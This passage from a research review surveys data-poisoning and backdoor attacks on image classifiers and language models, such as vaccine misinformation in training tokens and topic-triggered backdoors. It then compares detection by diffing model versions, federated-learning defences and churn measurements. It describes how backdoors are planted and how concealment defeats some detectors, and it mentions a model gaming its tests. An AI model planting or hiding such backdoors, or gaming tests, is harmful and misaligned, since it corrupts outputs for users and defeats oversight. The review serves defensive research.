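Larger models seem more vulnerable. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) poisoned neural networks of several sizes in 1,626 runs, changing labels within groups that annotators had defined, such as comments about one religion. With two thirds of a group's labels wrong, the largest models took 89% more damage than the smallest on census records, 45% more on internet comments and 22% more on photographs of celebrities. This is probably because a small model lacks the capacity to learn a separate rule for a small group and has to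 treat it like similar inputs. The clearest case was a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, where error rose by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 points in one several times larger.

The smallest groups were hard to damage. Their error rose by an average of only 4 points in the comments and 9 in the celebrity photographs. Jagielski and colleagues did great damage to clusters of a few dozen examples, but their clusters came from the victim model's own type of network, so they contained inputs that the model already treated alike. When they attacked groups defined by recorded attributes in the census data, the average damage in the five worst-hit groups was 20 points, compared with 37 for clusters. When they drew the photograph clusters from a different kind of network, the average for the five worst fell from 62 points to 16.

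A small demographic group may therefore be safer than the cluster results suggest, unless the model has learned to treat it as a group. Clusters taken from a separate image model may also be a poor guide for a regional search, because damage probably spreads among inputs that the victim model represents as similar, and the separate model may group inputs differently.

The two studies of susceptibility also disagree about the effect of group size, since Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups took more damage. The studies measured different things: Gupta and colleagues poisoned a fixed share of each group, so larger groups received more false labels, while Rose and colleagues counted the total number of false examples needed. The difference between linear models and neural networks may also contribute to the disagreement. Neither study tested a model close to the size of current language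 models.

### Medical misinformation in language models

The best-known experiment on a language model is a simulated attack that Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, reports the main conclusion that a small amount of medical misinformation in the training data can make a model harmful. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 generated articles. Harmful content rose by 4.8%.

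TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted, which weakens the experiment as evidence for regional damage. The damaged region may have been all of medicine, or something larger. TechSpot also reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the lowest level of poisoning, but that figure means little without the clean model's error rate.

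Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, report that the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on benchmarks, although they don't make clear which benchmarks. They note that two common medical benchmarks, MedQA and PubMedQA, use exam-style questions that mainly test recall, so a model can pass them and still give bad advice about vaccines. Goh and colleagues predict, plausibly but without test results, that tests of clinical reasoning would expose poisoned models more often.

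Whether a comparison of versions would have done better depends on what "4.8%" means. If harmful answers became 4.8 percentage points more common, the comparison would need about 260 monitored answers on the affected topic, according to the power formula used earlier. This assumes that staff test only that topic and that clean retraining changes 5% of the judgements. If 4.8% is a relative rise, say from 6.7% of answers to 7%, the comparison would need about 30,000. A developer could generate that many answers, but somebody or something would have to judge whether the disputed ones were harmful.

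In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) studied a narrower subject, breast cancer treatment. They fine-tuned BioGPT, a biomedical relative of GPT-2, on answers that included an unsuitable drug or procedure, and those terms then appeared much more often in its responses. When asked what to give a patient with diarrhoea, one poisoned model recommended mesna, which protects the bladder, instead of loperamide, the correct answer.

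In the experiments by Das and colleagues, poisoning lowered ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 1.00 to 0.73 in the version already fine-tuned on patients' notes and from 0.85 to 0.69 in the other version. Fluency scores barely changed, and the poisoned models' text even scored as slightly more natural. The paper concludes that standard scores hardly differ between poisoned and clean answers, which is true of fluency but not of ROUGE. A hospital that checked answers against a trusted set would have had a reason to look closer. The study doesn't give the amount of poison, and it tested only questions about breast cancer, so the effect on other topics is unknown.

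### Backdoors in language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. Planting a backdoor activated by a trigger took roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every size. The Decoder reported that 250 were enough in *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned share of the data fell by about the same factor without weakening the attack much.

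Souly and colleagues' result for backdoors may not carry over to natural regions. A backdoor's trigger can be something that genuine text almost never contains, so nothing in the training data contradicts the poison, however much clean text there is. Genuine text about vaccines does contradict vaccine misinformation, and a larger dataset contains more of it. Alber and colleagues assumed that the poison has to grow with the data. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a model trained on two trillion tokens would need 40,000 poisoned articles, the same share as before. Souly and colleagues' result shows that this assumption fails for backdoors, but it does not settle whether the assumption is right for a topic.

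Some backdoor triggers are topics. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes a poisoned model that struggles to classify, summarise, edit or translate any text that mentions Joe Biden. Goh and colleagues cite it as showing that 100 poisoned examples can be enough to bias a model's outputs. Because people mention presidents in ordinary prompts, this backdoor also damages a region of normal inputs, and a monitoring set with enough political text would include inputs from that region.

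Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, the poison was 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but the model that wrote them had been instructed to answer in German. A second model never answered in German when fine-tuned on these lists alone. When fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones for other users, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

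The effect also occurs without this form of transmission between models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, some of which had a white patch and a wrong label. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the model gave that wrong label to 61% of other patched digits, up from 10%. Its labels for digits without the patch barely changed. In a third experiment, the training data contained examples of a model gaming its tests under a prompt that asked it to. Mixing in ordinary examples raised the share of misaligned answers from 7% to 16% under that prompt but did not change it under a normal prompt.

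Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so those examples alone can't show which of the two the strange behaviour depends on. Clean examples of the same task show that it depends on the trigger, because they contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

A batch can therefore look harmless when a developer screens it on its own, yet become harmful in combination with the next. This could also mislead engineers who investigate after comparing versions. If the poison arrived in January but had no effect until clean data arrived in February, engineers who examined only February's data would find nothing wrong. However, Clarke and colleagues tested triggers, and the effect may be weaker in a natural region, where genuine examples contradict the poison.

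### Whether comparing versions would have caught these attacks

Jagielski and colleagues used their clean models only to measure the damage, but one can roughly estimate from their figures whether a defender with the same two models could have found the attack.

The worst photograph region contained about 0.5% of the training images, so it should also contain about 50 of the 10,000 test images. A 74-point rise in error there means about 37 new mistakes. A one-sided McNemar test needs at least 15 new mistakes to flag one region among 1,000, so a search that included this region would have found the attack easily. The worst face region had about 12 new mistakes among 25 faces. A search of 100 regions would have flagged it, but a search of 1,000 would not.

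These estimates assume that one candidate region matches the attacked cluster exactly. If the best candidate were the same size but contained only half of the attacked inputs, it would still include about 18 new mistakes for the photographs, enough for detection, but only about six for the faces, too few to detect the attack even in a search of 100 regions. Detecting an attack this small therefore depends on a larger monitoring set or on clusters that happen to match the attacked inputs closely.

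These experiments did not measure the disagreement that a month of new patients would add in each region, so the estimates also leave it out. Most of the experiments poisoned a model in a single round of training, not over many updates. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which considers language models that developers update with new text, notes that researchers know little about how sustained exposure to subtly corrupted data affects a model internally.

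These results also don't show how often such attacks happen, because the researchers added the poison themselves. A real attacker first has to get material into the training data and then, as The Decoder notes, get past any defences applied after training. An attacker may be able to get material into the data for a model trained on the public web just by publishing a page that the developer happens to collect, but getting it into a hospital's X-ray archive would usually take an insider or a break-in.

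## Experiments: detecting poisoning by comparing versions

Published error rates suggest that a regional search should have easily found the worst attack on photographs, but this has not been tested. The closest test is of BaFFLe, a 2020 defence in which participants compare each new version of a shared model with earlier versions, one class at a time. Other researchers have compared versions on incoming training data, or compared a suspect language model with the clean model it came from.

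### How BaFFLe compares versions

Federated learning lets many parties, called clients, train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few clients, each client trains it further on its own data, and the server averages their changes into a new version.

A malicious client can send back a poisoned change. Many systems hide the individual changes from the server to protect privacy, so the server can't look for the culprit directly. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, therefore check only the new version of the shared model, as follows:

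1. The server sends ten randomly chosen clients the new version and a history of versions that it accepted earlier.
2. Each client runs all of them on its own labelled data. For every class, it calculates the share of its images that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get this label.
3. The client subtracts these error rates between each version and the next. With ten classes, every update becomes a list of 20 numbers.
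4. The client measures how unusual the latest list is with the local outlier factor. This compares how tightly a point's nearest neighbours surround it with how tightly those neighbours are themselves surrounded. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a larger value means that the point is more isolated.
5. The client votes against the new version if this factor is higher than the average for the latest accepted updates.
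6. The server discards the new version if enough clients vote against it. In the main tests, five votes were enough.

For example, a client might have 500 images, including 50 cars. If the old version misread three of the cars and the new one misreads eight, the entry for cars changes by 5/500, or one percentage point. To allow for normal churn, the client compares this change with those in earlier updates instead of deciding in advance whether one point is a lot.

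### Results on photographs and handwriting

Andreina and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 clients, with roughly 500 images each, and the FEMNIST handwriting dataset among 3,550 clients, with roughly 200 each. They trained the shared model until it was stable. A single malicious client then tried to replace it with a poisoned version three times in each of five runs.

On CIFAR-10, the poisoned version labelled cars in front of a striped background as birds. The researchers call this a backdoor, but it is also an attack on a natural region of inputs, because such cars appear in ordinary, unaltered photographs. On FEMNIST, the poisoned version labelled every image of one class as another class.

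The table shows the results when clients voted, with or without an extra vote from the server. The ranges cover different ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

| Length of history | CIFAR-10 attacks missed | CIFAR-10 false alarms | FEMNIST attacks missed | FEMNIST false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 versions | 0–10% | 0.7–3.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 versions | 0% | 2.1–4.3% | 0% | 0% |
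| 30 versions | 0–60% | 0–3.2% | 0–10% | 0% |

The defence worked very well with a history of 20 versions, but these results probably overstate its performance a little, because the researchers chose 20 after seeing them. The tests were also small, with at most 15 attacks in each setting. A defence that misses none of 15 attacks could still have a true miss rate of up to about 18%.

The length of the history mattered a lot. Andreina and colleagues suggest that ten versions were too few to show what normal updates look like on FEMNIST. They think 30 versions included too many small outliers, which made a poisoned update look less unusual. A hospital that retrains monthly would need almost two years to collect 20 versions, and the best number for its classifier might be different.

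Voting reduced the false alarms. When the server alone checked CIFAR-10 updates with a history of 20, it rejected 11% to 19% of the clean ones. A false alarm does little harm here, since it wastes one round out of thousands.

### Detection through side effects

None of the clients that checked the model had any of the attacker's images of cars in front of stripes, so they could detect the attack only through its side effects on other images. This is another partial exception to the rule that the monitoring set has to include inputs from the damaged region. A defender can notice an attack without sampling its target if the attack does enough damage elsewhere.

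The attack in these tests was unusually abrupt, though. The malicious client controlled its whole update and tried to replace the shared model in one round. An attacker who can only add false examples to a training set may cause much smaller side effects. In the photograph attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, error outside the target region rose by 1.3 percentage points on average. At that rate, a client with 50 images per class would see less than one extra mistake per class on average.

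Clients that have images from the damaged region might not do much better. The worst-hit region in those photograph attacks made up about 0.5% of the data, so a client with 500 images would have two or three from it and see about two new mistakes. Ten clients together would see about 18, enough to flag the region in a search of 1,000 regions. Voting loses much of this evidence because each client reports only yes or no. If clients instead reported their counts of new mistakes in each region, the server could add them up.

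Andreina and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. Clients and server together missed none of these attacks, clients alone missed 0% to 11%, and the server alone missed 0% to 33%, depending on how the data were divided. Judging by these percentages, each setting had only nine attacks, so 11% would be one miss. In the same tests, the defence missed 11% of ordinary attacks in one setting where the main results show no misses.

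The researchers attribute this resistance to the variety of the clients' private data, which an attacker cannot see. Keeping at least part of the monitoring set secret should help a hospital for the same reason.

Another experiment tested the defence on a model that had already been poisoned. The attacker poisoned the model at rounds 100 and 300, and the defence started at round 530. The defence then caught every later attack except one on FEMNIST. This is weak evidence that the method tolerates earlier poisoning, because the effects of the early attacks faded quickly while the model was still immature. On CIFAR-10 they had largely gone within a round. A hospital with false labels in its archive would train on them again every month, so the damage would probably last.

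### Later defences in federated learning

Many later defences compare clients with each other instead of comparing successive versions of the shared model. *BackdoorIndicator*, by Li and Dai, reviews several, including DeepSight. DeepSight measures how the predicted scores of each client's model differ from those of the shared model, then groups clients with similar differences. Each measurement still compares a model before and after training, but it covers only one client's contribution.

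*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) uses the same local outlier factor as BaFFLe, but applies it to clients. Honest clients resemble each other and score close to 1. The method removes the clients that stand out and then repeats the calculation, because removing the more obvious attackers may expose a well-hidden one. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) addresses decentralised learning, where detection relies on local neighbourhoods of participants.

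Comparing clients can also fail, because honest clients with unusual data can differ from each other more than a careful attacker differs from them. Li and Dai found that FLAME, a leading defence of this type, caught all the attacks in one setting and none in another, where the poisoned updates were closer to honest ones.

In Li and Dai's own method, the server uses unrelated images to teach the shared model a harmless extra task before each round. A model normally forgets such a task during further training, but Li and Dai noticed that planting a backdoor with the same target label helps preserve it. The server therefore treats a client as suspicious if its returned model still performs the extra task well.

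Most of these methods need several clients and access to each client's model. BaFFLe does not need that access. A single hospital with one archive can compare only successive versions of its own model, unless it trains a separate model on the data from each scanner or clinic.

### Old and new outputs on incoming training data

Versions can be compared on new training data as well as on a monitoring set. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) run an old and a current version on each new training image before the model learns from it. They call the difference between the two outputs Memorization Discrepancy and usually measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

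They designed it for an attack on models that learn from a continuous stream of data. The attacker makes tiny changes to many images, which do limited harm by themselves but prepare the model for a final batch that ruins its accuracy in a single step. The attacker calculates these changes to work against the current version of the model. An older version responds differently to the changed images, so the two versions' outputs should differ more on poisoned images than on clean ones.

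How far back the old version has to be depends on the model. The table gives the average discrepancy for two image networks trained on CIFAR-10. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Age of the old version | ResNet, clean images | ResNet, poisoned images | VGG-11, clean images | VGG-11, poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 20 epochs | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
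| 28 epochs | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 epochs | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

For ResNet, even a recent reference version separated the average discrepancy on poisoned images from the average on clean ones. For VGG-11, the poisoned images looked no more unusual than clean ones until the researchers went back 28 epochs. Going further back also increased the discrepancy on clean images, the same problem a hospital has with an old reference version.

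Zhu and colleagues then used the measure in a defence that adjusts suspicious images to undo the attacker's changes. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced a model's accuracy from 86.3% to 50.4% without a defence, and to 77.3% with theirs. That was 2 points better than the best existing defence, which reached 75.3%. The margin was 1 point on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points on images of house numbers.

When there was no attack, the new defence reduced accuracy less than an existing defence that adjusts every image. After training on clean CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was 84.7% with the new defence and 77.2% with the existing one. Accuracy was higher still, at 86.2%, with gradient clipping, a simple method that limits how much each batch can change the model. A developer who expected few attacks might reasonably prefer gradient clipping.

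Attackers who accounted for the measure did less damage the more closely they kept to its limits, which is encouraging. But the attacks in all these tests targeted overall accuracy, so the tests don't show whether the measure can detect damage to one region.

It would also miss the attack on the hospital's classifier. Both versions' outputs depend on the image and not its label, so the discrepancy stays the same if an insider changes the label of a child's X-ray from "pneumonia" to "no finding". Comparing each version's answer with the new label would be more useful, since a reliable older version would disagree with many of the false labels.

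### What AEGIS tested

Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS to decide whether a retrained medical model is fit to replace the released one. They propose adding a comparison of versions by patient group, but their experiments tested other parts of the system.

In the first experiment, AEGIS assessed 11 successive versions of the sepsis predictor. It approved the first six, which the researchers had trained on data from one hospital. They then constructed five scenarios to trigger the system's possible decisions, from approval to outright rejection, and AEGIS made the intended decision each time. As they point out, this verifies the decision rules but doesn't show that the system can detect unplanned changes.

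A second experiment tested whether AEGIS could tell patients of one hospital from those of another. The system runs a statistical test on each of 34 patient measurements and combines the results into a drift score. With batches of 25 patients, the score's ROC-AUC was 0.82, and with 100 or more it was 1.00.

With 100 patients, the ROC-AUC was perfect because every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, but none reached the alarm threshold that the researchers had set beforehand. With 200 patients, 11% of the second hospital's batches reached it, and with 500 all of them did. There were no false alarms at any size. A hospital that relied on the ROC-AUC alone would conclude that 100 patients were enough, when it needed 500 to detect every batch.

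The drift score covers only the model's inputs, so it would not reveal a poisoned classifier.

A third experiment did compare versions, but only by one overall number. AEGIS accepted a new brain-tumour model only if it matched the last released version on a fixed test set, scored by how well the model's outline of the tumour overlapped with the correct one. The seventh update scored 0.742, the next five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, and AEGIS rejected all five. The experiment had no attacker. The newer versions had learned from a different group of patients, and some of them scored better on incoming scans than the released version did. A rule like this can stop a model that is worse overall, but it could miss damage confined to one region of inputs because the score is an average.

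### Shadow versions in hospitals

The proposed extension would keep older, validated versions running in the background and compare their predictions with the current version's. A sudden rise in disagreement, especially within one patient group, could trigger an alarm or block an update. Afdideh and colleagues say this needs testing against realistic poisoning, after measuring how much versions normally disagree.

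They argue that an attack designed to leave overall metrics unchanged typically can't also preserve the pattern of agreement between versions. Part of this is true by definition. Whenever the old version is right and the new one is wrong, the two disagree, so the disagreement rate in a region is at least as large as the rise in error there.

The rest of the argument depends on the word "typically", and they give no measurements to support it. The argument fails whenever one of the method's four premises fails, for instance if the old version contains the same poison. The three backdoored world models that passed for clean ones in *When the World Lies* are also evidence against it. That evidence is weak because the checks there used overall measures.

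Afdideh and colleagues are also too optimistic about timing. They hope for a warning before poisoned data spread into the training sets, but false labels can change a model's answers only after it has trained on them. Comparing versions would still be valuable if it stopped the hospital from releasing the poisoned version and prompted staff to clean the archive before the next round.

Abtahi and colleagues made a similar and equally untested proposal nine months earlier, in January 2026. Their framework, MEDLEY, includes three signs of poisoning: disagreement rises for particular patient groups, it appears when ordinary drift would not explain it, and it concentrates near certain decision boundaries. Abtahi and Seoane worked on both papers, so neither is independent support for the other.

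Their version adds classifiers from other suppliers, which could help staff interpret a disagreement. If several classifiers agree with each other but differ from their own older versions, medicine has probably changed. If one supplier's classifier differs from the rest, staff should suspect that supplier's data. This rule is sensible unless the suppliers share poisoned training data, in which case staff would mistake the attack for a change in medicine.

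For the attack on the pneumonia classifier, Abtahi and colleagues list disagreement between models only as a secondary defence. Their primary defences are checks on incoming data and spectral signatures, a filter that did no better than random removal in Jagielski and colleagues' tests on film reviews. Given that result, the order should perhaps be reversed, though neither defence has been tested in this scenario.

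### Language models and their clean base models

Many language models are fine-tuned copies of a public base model, so their developers, unlike hospitals, have a clean reference as long as the base itself is clean.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used this to test several comparison methods on the same models. They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Three had an unusual string of characters as the trigger. The other two had ordinary topics, which makes them close to regional attacks:

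- When a prompt was about classical music, the model worked a remark about whales into its answer. It did this on 79% of new prompts about classical music and on 2% of other prompts.
- When a prompt was about Elon Musk, the model took a negative view of him. An AI judge rated 100% of its answers to new prompts about Musk as negative, compared with 1% of its answers to other prompts.

The training data also paired normal answers with prompts on neighbouring subjects, such as other kinds of music and 20 other public figures, so the model had to learn a fairly precise boundary.

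Each method in the study compared the suspect model with its base, without searching region by region, and produced a ranked list of the words that had gained importance. The researchers then checked where a word describing the planted behaviour, such as "whale", ranked among 72,558 candidates.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared outputs on 1,000 ordinary texts using Diff Mining, a method from Kocher and colleagues. It ranked a whale-related word first for both the classical-music backdoor and another backdoor that made the model bring up whales after a particular string. None of the second model's answers to ordinary prompts mentioned whales, but its probability of mentioning them had risen slightly, so Diff Mining detected a change that reading those answers would have missed.

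As with BaFFLe, the method found the attack through its side effects on other inputs, which an attack may not have. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the backdoors to leave no trace on ordinary text, the output comparison usually failed, and no method they tried worked against every kind of concealment.

A regional search would not need such traces if its monitoring set included the right topic. If the set had 20 prompts about classical music, the backdoor would change about 16 of the answers, just above the 15 needed to flag one region among 1,000. This estimate assumes that a human or automatic judge recognises an irrelevant remark about whales as a change for the worse.

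Comparing the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, worked best overall. The strongest version of this method ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Calculating this score requires knowing the target word beforehand, and a real investigator wouldn't know it. The score measures how useful the list would be as a starting point, but the investigator would still have to spot "whale" among words like "the" and "for".

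Another weight comparison searched for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranked the trigger first or second in some of the models, and a developer could use such a ranking to choose which topic to add to the monitoring set.

For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes were false. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and comparing that model with the base model turned up refusal words. But the control, which had only learned to refuse, produced the same words, so the comparison had detected training about refusals, whether or not it was malicious. The trigger search likewise ranked the trigger just as high in models that had seen it without learning anything bad. As in Kaplan's experiment, the comparison needs both a clean base model and a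 matching version trained on harmless data.

### Internal activity compared with outputs

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, argues that poisoning shows up inside a model before it shows up in the text. He fine-tuned small language models on medical advice, some of which was harmful, and compared them with their base models as follows:

1. Run both models on 10 to 30 medical prompts and record their internal activity at one layer.
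2. Subtract one from the other.
3. Pass the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.
4. Remove the features that mostly reflect writing style, and measure how large the remaining difference is.
5. Compare the result with the same figure for models fine-tuned on harmless data.

On a model with half a billion parameters, this separated poisoned from clean versions with an ROC-AUC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave about 0.5, the same as chance, so the score doesn't respond to just any training. The ROC-AUC dropped to about 0.82 for one of the other three models, and to between 0.82 and 0.86 with low-rank fine-tuning, a common method that takes less compute and restricts how far training can change the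 weights.

Parekh describes the poisoning as invisible to every defence that uses outputs, but his evidence is weak. In his tests, harmful text did not appear until 7.5% of the training examples were harmful. He looked for it by exaggerating the difference between the two models and reading the answers to 30 prompts. Even if none of 30 answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could be almost 10%.

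Output probabilities did much better in another of his tests, which measured how well each method could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs achieved an ROC-AUC of 0.96, the same as CANARY. Comparing the full output distributions could therefore still work at low levels of poisoning, where generated text may be a poor signal.

### Diluted poison and long training

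Many experiments that compare models use an update devoted to one subject, which is easier to detect than a real update with a little poison in it. Kocher and colleagues tested the effect of dilution by mixing fine-tuning data with ordinary text. Diff Mining still found relevant words when there was twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, and at every ratio tested it outperformed a method based on internal activity.

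They also separated two subjects learned in the same update. After a model had trained on false facts about cake baking and Python comments, one list of words was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the artificial training documents. An investigator would have to recognise such a list as harmless.

But even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the data came from the subject in question, while the worst attack on photographs needed poison equal to only half a percent of the training data. It is unclear how well these word lists would work at that level.

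*Layer of Truth* follows models through long training runs on text that contains false facts. In one case, a model with 3 billion parameters learned that Marseille is the capital of France. It still gave this answer at checkpoint 11,800, but by then its output read like a travel forum post asking for tips. The false facts generally took hold while the model still wrote coherently, and its writing deteriorated later, typically after checkpoint 1,000.

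A regional comparison would be most likely to detect the poisoning during the first stage, when the false answers stand out from otherwise normal ones. Later, almost every answer would differ from the reference version's. Developers should therefore compare checkpoints often and always include the one from before the training began as a reference, because later checkpoints may already contain the same false facts.

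### Labels, clean histories and natural regions

The designs differ most in whether they need correct answers. All of them need something clean to compare with.

| Work | What it compares | Needs correct answers | What has to be clean | Damage in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreina and colleagues | Errors in each class | Yes | Recent versions, ideally about 20 | One kind of car photograph, or one class of handwriting |
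| Zhu and colleagues | Outputs on incoming images | No | An earlier version | Loss of overall accuracy |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights, internal activity or output probabilities | No | The base model | Five backdoors, two with topics as triggers |
| Parekh | Internal activity | No | The base model and some fine-tuned copies | Harmful medical advice |
| Afdideh and colleagues, Abtahi and colleagues (proposals) | Outputs for each patient group | No | Earlier validated versions | None tested |

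BaFFLe can tell a worse version from a better one because its clients have labels. The label-free methods can run on far more data, but their results are harder to interpret, as the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues show. Labelling only the inputs on which versions disagree would combine the two approaches.

A history of clean model versions is harder to replace. BaFFLe's early attacks faded by themselves, and the language-model studies start from a base model known to be clean. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether comparing versions would work for a hospital that discovers the poisoning six months late and isn't sure which of its old versions to trust.

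Three of the attacks targeted natural regions: cars in front of stripes, classical music and Elon Musk. The detectors in all three cases worked from classes or word lists and did not search for the damaged region. BaFFLe's clean updates also came from a fixed pool of images, whereas a hospital's new version has learned from a month of new patients.

A more direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could train a series of clean image classifiers on a growing dataset, poison one cluster in the next version's training data, as Jagielski and colleagues did, and ask a second team to look for the poisoned cluster without telling them whether there had been an attack. Repeating this with many clusters and many clean updates would give the detection rate and false-alarm rate of a regional search.

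## Measurements: how much clean versions differ and what an alarm means

The calculations so far assume that clean retraining changes about 5% of the classifier's answers. Published measurements for image classifiers range from 6% to 51%, depending on the model and the kind of image. A hospital therefore has to measure how much its own clean versions differ in each region before it can tell whether a difference is unusual.

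### Churn between versions with equal accuracy

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to churn. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. Churn is 1% if the new version only corrects errors, but 19% if it corrects every old error and makes new ones on 9% of inputs. In general, churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates (*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, 2021). Two versions of the hospital's classifier that each misclassify 10% of X-rays could therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them.

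*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting point. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. The paper counts negative flips, which are right answers that become wrong, after several kinds of clean update.

| Change between versions | Change in accuracy | Negative flips, share of all test images |
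|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the same images | −0.05 points | 6.4% |
| Twice as many training images per class | +4.9 points | 4.0% |
| 1,000 classes instead of 500, tested on the original 500 | −4.4 points | 8.1% |

Retraining on the same images produced about 30% of the negative flips expected from two models with independent mistakes, so clean versions share most of their errors. Starting the new model from the old one's weights did not get rid of the flips.

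Developers can reduce churn by training the new version to imitate the old one on all examples, giving extra weight to those the old one got right. With this method, Yan and colleagues cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, while overall error rose by about 0.2 points. Lower churn makes a given amount of damage easier to detect. Imitation might also weaken new poison, since the old version's answers contradict the false labels, but it would help preserve any poison the old version already contained. None of these studies of churn tested either effect.

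### Churn in particular groups

Many models can fit the same training data and score equally well on the same test. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data don't specify how the model should behave on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a larger network with much more pre-training. The copies of each network differed only in their random seed, and their accuracy on the standard test varied by about 0.1 points.

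| Test images | Average disagreement, ResNet-50 | Average disagreement, BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, all classes | 16% | 6% |
| Standard test, 113 selected classes | 25% | 9% |
| The same 113 classes in unusual settings | 51% | 25% |

A hospital that assumed 16% churn everywhere would raise an alarm over the unusual photographs after every clean update.

The same study found similar but smaller effects in medicine. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that installs a new scanner should therefore expect model versions to disagree more on that scanner's images, even if nobody has poisoned the data.

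Small groups also vary more by chance. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. To check whether group size explained this, the researchers shuffled the skin types among the images and measured the variation again. Chance could easily explain the variation in three of the four groups tested, but less easily in the fourth, a group of 798 images (p = 0.03).

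### Churn in language-model updates

Recent measurements for language models show the same unevenness. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For two of the updates, the table gives the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong.

| Task | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
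|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 8% | 3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20% | 5% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 10% | 14% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 29% | 29% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29% | 41% |

A loss of 15% of the right answers would be strikingly large in school mathematics but unusually small in exam questions. Llama's overall accuracy on those exam questions fell by only 0.6 points.

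Language models often answer the same question differently, so a single answer per question is a noisy measure. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked the same two pairs of models 2,000 of the exam questions ten times each. Llama gained 1.6 points overall but became reliably worse on 10% of questions. Qwen gained 2.8 points and became worse on 13%, though shuffling the version labels could produce as many losses. Llama got worse in physics and better in economics, law and psychology, while Qwen got worse only in law.

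Cacioli also compared these results for Llama with a single run of each version. Of the 329 questions on which the single runs differed, 83 had no reliable change. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that changed reliably. Three runs per question would remove most of this noise.

The largest commercial models also change between versions. Xu and Wu measured the upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol and found that, on benchmarks where the average score rose, the models still got reliably worse at 4.4% to 8.3% of questions. Accuracy on 57 medical questions fell by 3.2 points with GPT-5.5, then rose by 6.2 points with Sol. Accuracy on military science fell by 27.5 points and then rose by 16, but that category had only four questions.

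Churn can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models judge how relevant a text was to a search query. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human judges fell from 56% to 36% with one prompt and rose from 39% to 45% with another. A developer should therefore monitor with the prompts its customers use.

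Some updates shift one kind of output in a consistent direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked essays about two thirds of a grade step more harshly than Sonnet 4.5 on each of five criteria. In Amazon's Nova family, the newer model was more lenient.

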